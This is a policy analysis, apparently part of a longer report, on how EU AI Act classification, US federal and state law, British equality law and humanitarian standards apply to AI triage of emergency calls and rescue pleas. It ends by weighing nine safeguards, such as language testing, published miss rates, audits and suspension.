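In May 2026, the Commission published *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI Annex III* (2026), which includes examples for point 5(d). The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt final versions by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

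| Use of AI in the draft | High-risk under point 5(d)? |
|---|---|
| Prompting a call taker about signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
| Identifying life-threatening calls in a queue, with a person making the decision | Yes |
| Recommending where to send crews in a wildfire | Yes |
| Interpreting weather risks before an emergency, with people confirming the priorities | Listed, but exempt |
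| Transcribing calls and picking out keywords | No |
| Detecting new topics on social media, with no link to dispatch | No |

None of these examples is a filter that looks for individual pleas. If the woman in the flooded house posted a plea in an EU country, it probably wouldn't be an "emergency call" under the Act. The Act doesn't define the term, and the draft guidelines suggest looking to EU telecoms law, where an emergency communication goes from a user to an emergency center to get help. Texts and video are included. A public post addressed to nobody doesn't fit, although a direct message to the center's account might.

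However, the part of point 5(d) about dispatch priorities doesn't mention calls. If the fire service sends boats in the order the filter ranks posts, the filter sets dispatch priority, and the wording covers it. This would be true even if a human dispatcher approved each boat, because the wildfire system in the draft also leaves the decision to staff and still counts as high-risk. If the filter only shows that many people in a district are posting about floods, it is much closer to the excluded example of detecting new topics.

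Many filters fall between these two. They discard most posts and show the rest to staff, who decide what to do. Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs only a "preparatory task" and poses no significant risk of harm. A vendor would have a weak case for claiming this exemption, because staff can't send a boat to a family whose post they never saw. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory, and an urgency score for a single post looks like an evaluation. Splitting the filter from the ranking tool may not help the vendor either, because linked systems may count as one, according to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

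As the rules are worded, a filter that controls which individual pleas reach a dispatcher should count as high-risk. The best counterargument is the exempt weather example, where people also review the software's output before anyone acts. But analysts can compare a weather forecast with other information about the whole area, whereas staff who see only the posts that passed a filter can't judge the ones it removed.

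Under Article 25, a user who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's duties. This could happen if a vendor sells a filter for general monitoring and an agency starts using it to decide where to send boats during a flood. A small fire service is unlikely to be able to test and document someone else's software during a flood, so it should settle the intended purpose in the contract.

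The exclusion of transcription is harder to justify. If software drops the words "oxygen machine", a dispatcher who doesn't know Spanish may have no way of noticing. The draft has no example of translating emergency calls. On its page *Essential Services*, the Commission treats the translation of public benefit applications as exempt because it isn't decisive, but in an emergency, translation can be. Centers are also keen to buy these tools. In the European Emergency Number Association's *AI Special Project Final Report*, members listed language detection, transcription and interpretation among the most valuable uses of AI. If a classifier uses the transcript, treating the transcription software and the classifier as one system would bring transcription under the rules.

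### What the EU duties would reveal

From December 2027, makers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. The training and test data must be representative and account for the place where an agency will use the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups.

These duties could expose a large gap between groups, but the Act doesn't require recall as the measure. In the invented city, the maker could truthfully report the same accuracy for both groups despite their very different miss rates. The maker must give the figures to the agency but doesn't have to publish them. For emergency-call software under Annex III, the maker itself checks that the system complies before selling it.

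According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes group checks easier, because EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin and health, and auditors can't compare groups if they aren't allowed to record who belongs to them. Language data doesn't have this special protection, although it can hint at ethnic origin.

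Agencies that use high-risk systems will have duties too. They must:

- assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system
- tell people that the system helps make decisions about them
- keep the logs they control for at least six months
- suspend the system if they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents to the maker and the authorities.

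Before first use, public bodies and private providers of public services must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how the organization will handle complaints. A city doing this assessment could notice before a flood that nobody had tested the software in Somali, but it wouldn't be required to measure the miss rate in Somali.

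The Act may also leave a gap for medical software. It requires the assessment for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, but some emergency software may instead be high-risk because it is a medical device. On a literal reading, an agency wouldn't need to do the assessment for that software, and the other duties would start only in August 2028.

### Why US federal AI policy stops short of 911

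The main federal policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The uses presumed to be high-impact include safety-critical functions of emergency services and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. This makes the memo stronger on translation than the EU's draft guidelines.

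Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer human review or appeal where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and must stop using AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver.

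The memo covers only AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf. It would apply if the Coast Guard used AI to choose which rescue pleas to answer in another storm like Harvey, but not if Houston's 911 center used the same software for the same purpose. Even where the memo applies, an appeal is little use to someone stranded on a roof, so the testing beforehand matters more.

### Race, language and disability in US law

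Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which can include 911 centers. For decades, the Justice Department's regulations under this law also prohibited practices with a disparate impact, meaning a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. If a city's software missed far more urgent reports from one ethnic group, the department could have investigated without showing that anyone intended the disparity.

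The Department of Justice (2025) removed those provisions on 10 December 2025, ending the threat that it would enforce them. Individuals already couldn't sue under them, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could enforce them. Intentional discrimination is still unlawful (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025), but knowingly leaving a gap in place doesn't by itself prove intent.

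The department argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the old rules forced organizations to pay for impact analyses and pushed them toward "racial balancing". Supreme Court decisions give the first argument considerable support. The second is less convincing for triage, where an impact analysis may be the only way to find people the software missed. A city can also fix such a gap by improving a translation, without treating anyone differently because of race.

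Separate cutoffs by race explicitly use race, so under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause a city would have to show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Separate calibration by race can produce the same reading list and would probably face the same test. Calibrating by language is probably safer because it corrects for how accurately the software processes each language, but a court could still treat language as a stand-in for national origin.

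Federal language-access policy has weakened too. An executive order from 2000 required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to issue guidance for organizations they fund. President Trump revoked it in March 2025 when he made English the official language, and the Justice Department then withdrew its guidance. A 911 center can still offer interpreters, but one deciding whether to pay for tests in Vietnamese now has less federal guidance to follow and less reason to fear an investigation.

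Disability law still gives callers more specific protection. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require 911 services to give direct access to people who use text telephones, and require public bodies to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. The Justice Department's December 2025 rule changed only its Title VI regulations. If an AI agent repeatedly failed to understand a caller because of slurred speech, that caller could therefore have a stronger federal claim than one it misunderstood because of an accent.

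### States, Seattle and the 911 profession

State AI laws can apply to local centers, although legislators rarely write them with emergency calls in mind. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has required state and local agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. The requirement would cover an AI agent that answers the phone, but not a prompt that only the dispatcher sees.

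California has gone further on police reports written with AI. According to Police1, SB 524 requires a disclosure on every page and makes departments keep the original AI draft and the audio or video it was based on. An equivalent rule for triage would make a dispatch center keep the call, the transcript, the software's suggestion and the dispatcher's decision.

Seattle's surveillance ordinance might have applied to Corti's software. It requires a review of technologies that observe individuals in ways likely to raise social justice concerns, but the city never assessed the software under it, according to GeekWire. The case for a review is strong because the software analyzes calls in which people discuss their health, and the city's own technology officer had warned about equity risks in 2019. However, callers choose to give information to 911, and most people wouldn't describe software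 that helps a dispatcher as surveillance. The ordinance's purpose still favors a review, even if a court might decide that its wording doesn't require one.

A spokesperson for Mayor Katie Wilson said the city was developing a public framework for AI and would assess existing uses. But a city ordinance can't protect callers elsewhere, and Snohomish and Kitsap counties have also started using AI agents on their non-emergency lines.

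Professional standards could cover every center, though they are usually voluntary. Under NENA's call-answering standard, centers should answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. This is a useful measure of delay, but a center could meet it by counting an AI greeting as an answer while callers still waited for a person. In its planned AI standard, APCO's working group could require centers to report how long callers wait to reach a person and the miss rate for each language.

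### Britain and humanitarian agencies

British law shows how a general equality duty can apply to AI. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that the vendor might want to keep its data confidential, but held that this didn't excuse the police from their own duty.

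By the same reasoning, an ambulance service that buys triage software shouldn't rely on the vendor's overall recall. The duty requires the service to investigate the problem properly, but doesn't require equal miss rates, so a service could comply and still miss emergencies in some groups more often than in others. However, it couldn't reasonably claim to have investigated properly if it had never asked for results by group.

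In wars and failed states, there may be no regulator, so the main protection for a person who texts an aid agency's hotline from under rubble is the agency's own standards. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, publishes guidelines on handling data responsibly, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has a data protection handbook and an AI policy. These documents deal mostly with risks such as leaking a person's location to an armed group, and an agency could prevent such leaks while still discarding messages that ask for rescue.

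The Core Humanitarian Standard, which many aid organizations have adopted, is more relevant to misses. It commits them to communicating in ways people understand, involving communities in decisions and handling complaints. Aid agencies could apply it to triage by testing hotlines in the languages people speak and publishing the results. Donors could make this a condition of funding.

### Nine proposals and what they cost

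Some of these proposals are already law somewhere. Others come from critics of Seattle's system, including people quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls* (2026).

| Proposal | Who has proposed or adopted a version | Cause of misses it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell callers about the AI | Law professor Ryan Calo, Texas, the EU | None directly | Seconds per call |
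| Explain how a call was routed | Calo, the EU | None directly | Keeping and searching logs |
| Send uncertain cases to a person | New Orleans's 911 agency | Unclear speech, unfamiliar languages | Staff time and delay in a surge |
| Test in local languages before purchase | OMB, for testing in general | Poor transcription, translation or classification | About 33 hours per language |
| Publish miss rates by group | Computer scientist Franziska Roesner, for outcome data in general | Skewed scores, badly chosen cutoffs | About a day of reading per sample |
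| Independent audits | Britain's police inspectorate, for crime reports | The same, plus errors an agency overlooks | Outside reviewers |
| Report incidents | The EU | Faults that recur in several places | Investigating each case |
| Give residents a say | OMB, the Core Humanitarian Standard | Fear, distrust and poor access | Weeks or months of delay |
| Suspend the AI until evaluated | Experts in Seattle | Any fault in the AI | Losing its benefits |

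The estimate of 33 hours assumes that someone spends ten minutes writing and checking each of 200 test messages.

### Telling callers and explaining decisions

A two-second announcement before each of the 106 calls that Kerrville received in its worst hour would have taken about three and a half minutes in total. If callers hear it while they wait, it takes no dispatcher time. The more serious worry is that some callers will hang up, especially if they don't understand the announcement or fear that the government is recording them. A center could avoid much of this by putting details online in several languages and playing the spoken notice only on calls that an AI answers.

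There is no good evidence that disclosure lowers miss rates, but it is still worth doing because people can't complain about a system they don't know exists. Calo's proposed right to know how a call was routed would help those who suspect a mistake. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has not been postponed, but the classification rules it depends on have, so it probably can't help a caller before December 2027.

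Such a right also depends on records. Seattle publicly confirmed its live prompts more than two years after they began. If the city had kept logs for only the six months that the EU requires, most of the evidence from that period would have been deleted before callers knew to ask for it. Agencies should keep triage logs at least until the deadline for filing a lawsuit has passed, with strict limits on who can read them. Even then, people whose online pleas the software discarded may never learn that it made a decision they could ask to have explained.

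### People for uncertain cases, and tests before purchase

New Orleans's agent sends callers back to the queue for a human unless they clearly say yes. This protects callers when the software detects that it hasn't understood them, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

Waits for human review also grow when an emergency brings in many messages at once. If 60 uncertain messages in Creole arrive together and one speaker takes a minute over each, the last sender waits an hour. Models often disagree on romanized messages, so sending every disagreement to a person could create a long queue. An agency therefore needs speakers on call, a maximum wait and a rule that likely emergencies go first. Without these, a person can review an urgent message too late to help the sender.

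Testing before purchase costs less and gives the agency more leverage, because the vendor hasn't been paid yet. With 200 urgent messages in a language, an agency could measure a recall of about 80% to within 6 percentage points. If ten counties together prepared tests in ten languages, each would spend about 33 hours. OMB allows federal agencies without access to the model itself to test it by sending it queries, and a county could do the same. OMB also warns agencies to make sure vendors aren't training on the test data, so the counties should keep their messages secret and replace some of them each year.

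Scripted messages can reveal serious faults, although they will never capture all the noise and panic of a real call. Vendors can often fix these faults. In one benchmark, further training fixed faults in handling romanized and mixed-language messages. That result is some of the best evidence for any of the nine proposals, but it shows that testing can improve software, not that it has saved callers.

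### Published miss rates and independent audits

An agency that publishes its sample size and margin of error along with its miss rates can still make those rates look better by defining "urgent" narrowly. To prevent this, someone outside the agency has to choose the sample and check the decisions.

OMB requires an independent reviewer for impact assessments, but the reviewer comes from the same agency. The EU's check is stronger because regulators get full access to makers' documentation and test data, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the reports a particular city discarded. The police inspectorate's model in England and Wales is better suited to checking those reports. Crime recording there has improved greatly since 2014, which is encouraging but not proof that the model works, because other changes in policing may explain part of the improvement.

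A state could ease agencies' fear of lawsuits by keeping the findings of good-faith audits out of court, while leaving the original calls and logs available as evidence. It could also combine samples from several small centers, which would make it harder to identify callers from the published numbers.

### Incident reports and community say

Incident reporting could help most when many cities use the same product. If one city reports that callers with a certain accent are misheard, others could check for the problem before anyone is hurt. From December 2027, EU agencies will have to report deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

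Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the incident and connecting it to the AI. People who already struggle to reach an agency are probably the least likely to complain to it, so a database could make the worst-served group look safest. The OECD monitor's machine-written entry *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* classifies that case as a hazard because no harm had been reported, while the monitor's Seattle entry lists a death that apparently predates the live prompts. Comparing the two labels would not show which system misses more people. Incident reports work best as leads for auditors and shouldn't be counted to estimate a miss rate.

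Giving residents a say is the only proposal here that directly addresses emergencies nobody reports. A meeting with Haitian residents might reveal that people don't trust the agency, or that its text number doesn't work with their phone plans. A classifier can't detect either problem from messages it never received. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, isn't categorically against AI on 911 calls but thinks "the governance needs to match the stakes". Governance of software that can divert a sick person from an ambulance should include consulting the people most likely to be misunderstood.

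Public meetings can attract confident residents with free time and miss people who work nights or fear officials. Agencies can instead pay trusted local groups to gather views in the languages people speak. There is little evidence on whether this reduces misses in emergencies, and gathering views shouldn't delay an urgent repair. But the volunteers who translated and located messages after the Haiti earthquake showed that a community can supply knowledge an agency lacks.

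### Should a city switch the AI off first?

The experts argue that Seattle should suspend its AI because the city didn't show that the prompts were safe before using them, and callers shouldn't bear the risk while it finds out. The EU will require suspension only when a user has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, while US federal agencies must discontinue high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards.

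Switching the AI off also has drawbacks. If the prompts caused the whole 32% increase in Seattle's nurse-line transfers, removing them would return roughly 1,900 callers a year, or five a day, to the usual 911 response. Many of them might not need an ambulance, and sending one could make someone else wait longer. In New Orleans, suspending the agent would bring back the long queues after a crash. The case for suspension is therefore weaker there, especially because the agency already has recordings it could let outsiders audit.

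A partial suspension would be better for Seattle than a full one. The city could hide the prompts on a random half of eligible calls, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts, and compare ambulance waits, repeat calls and hospital visits. It would need to track what happens after a transfer. The trial would probably be too small to detect a modest rise in deaths, so the city should decide in advance to stop the trial if waits or repeat calls get clearly worse for any group.
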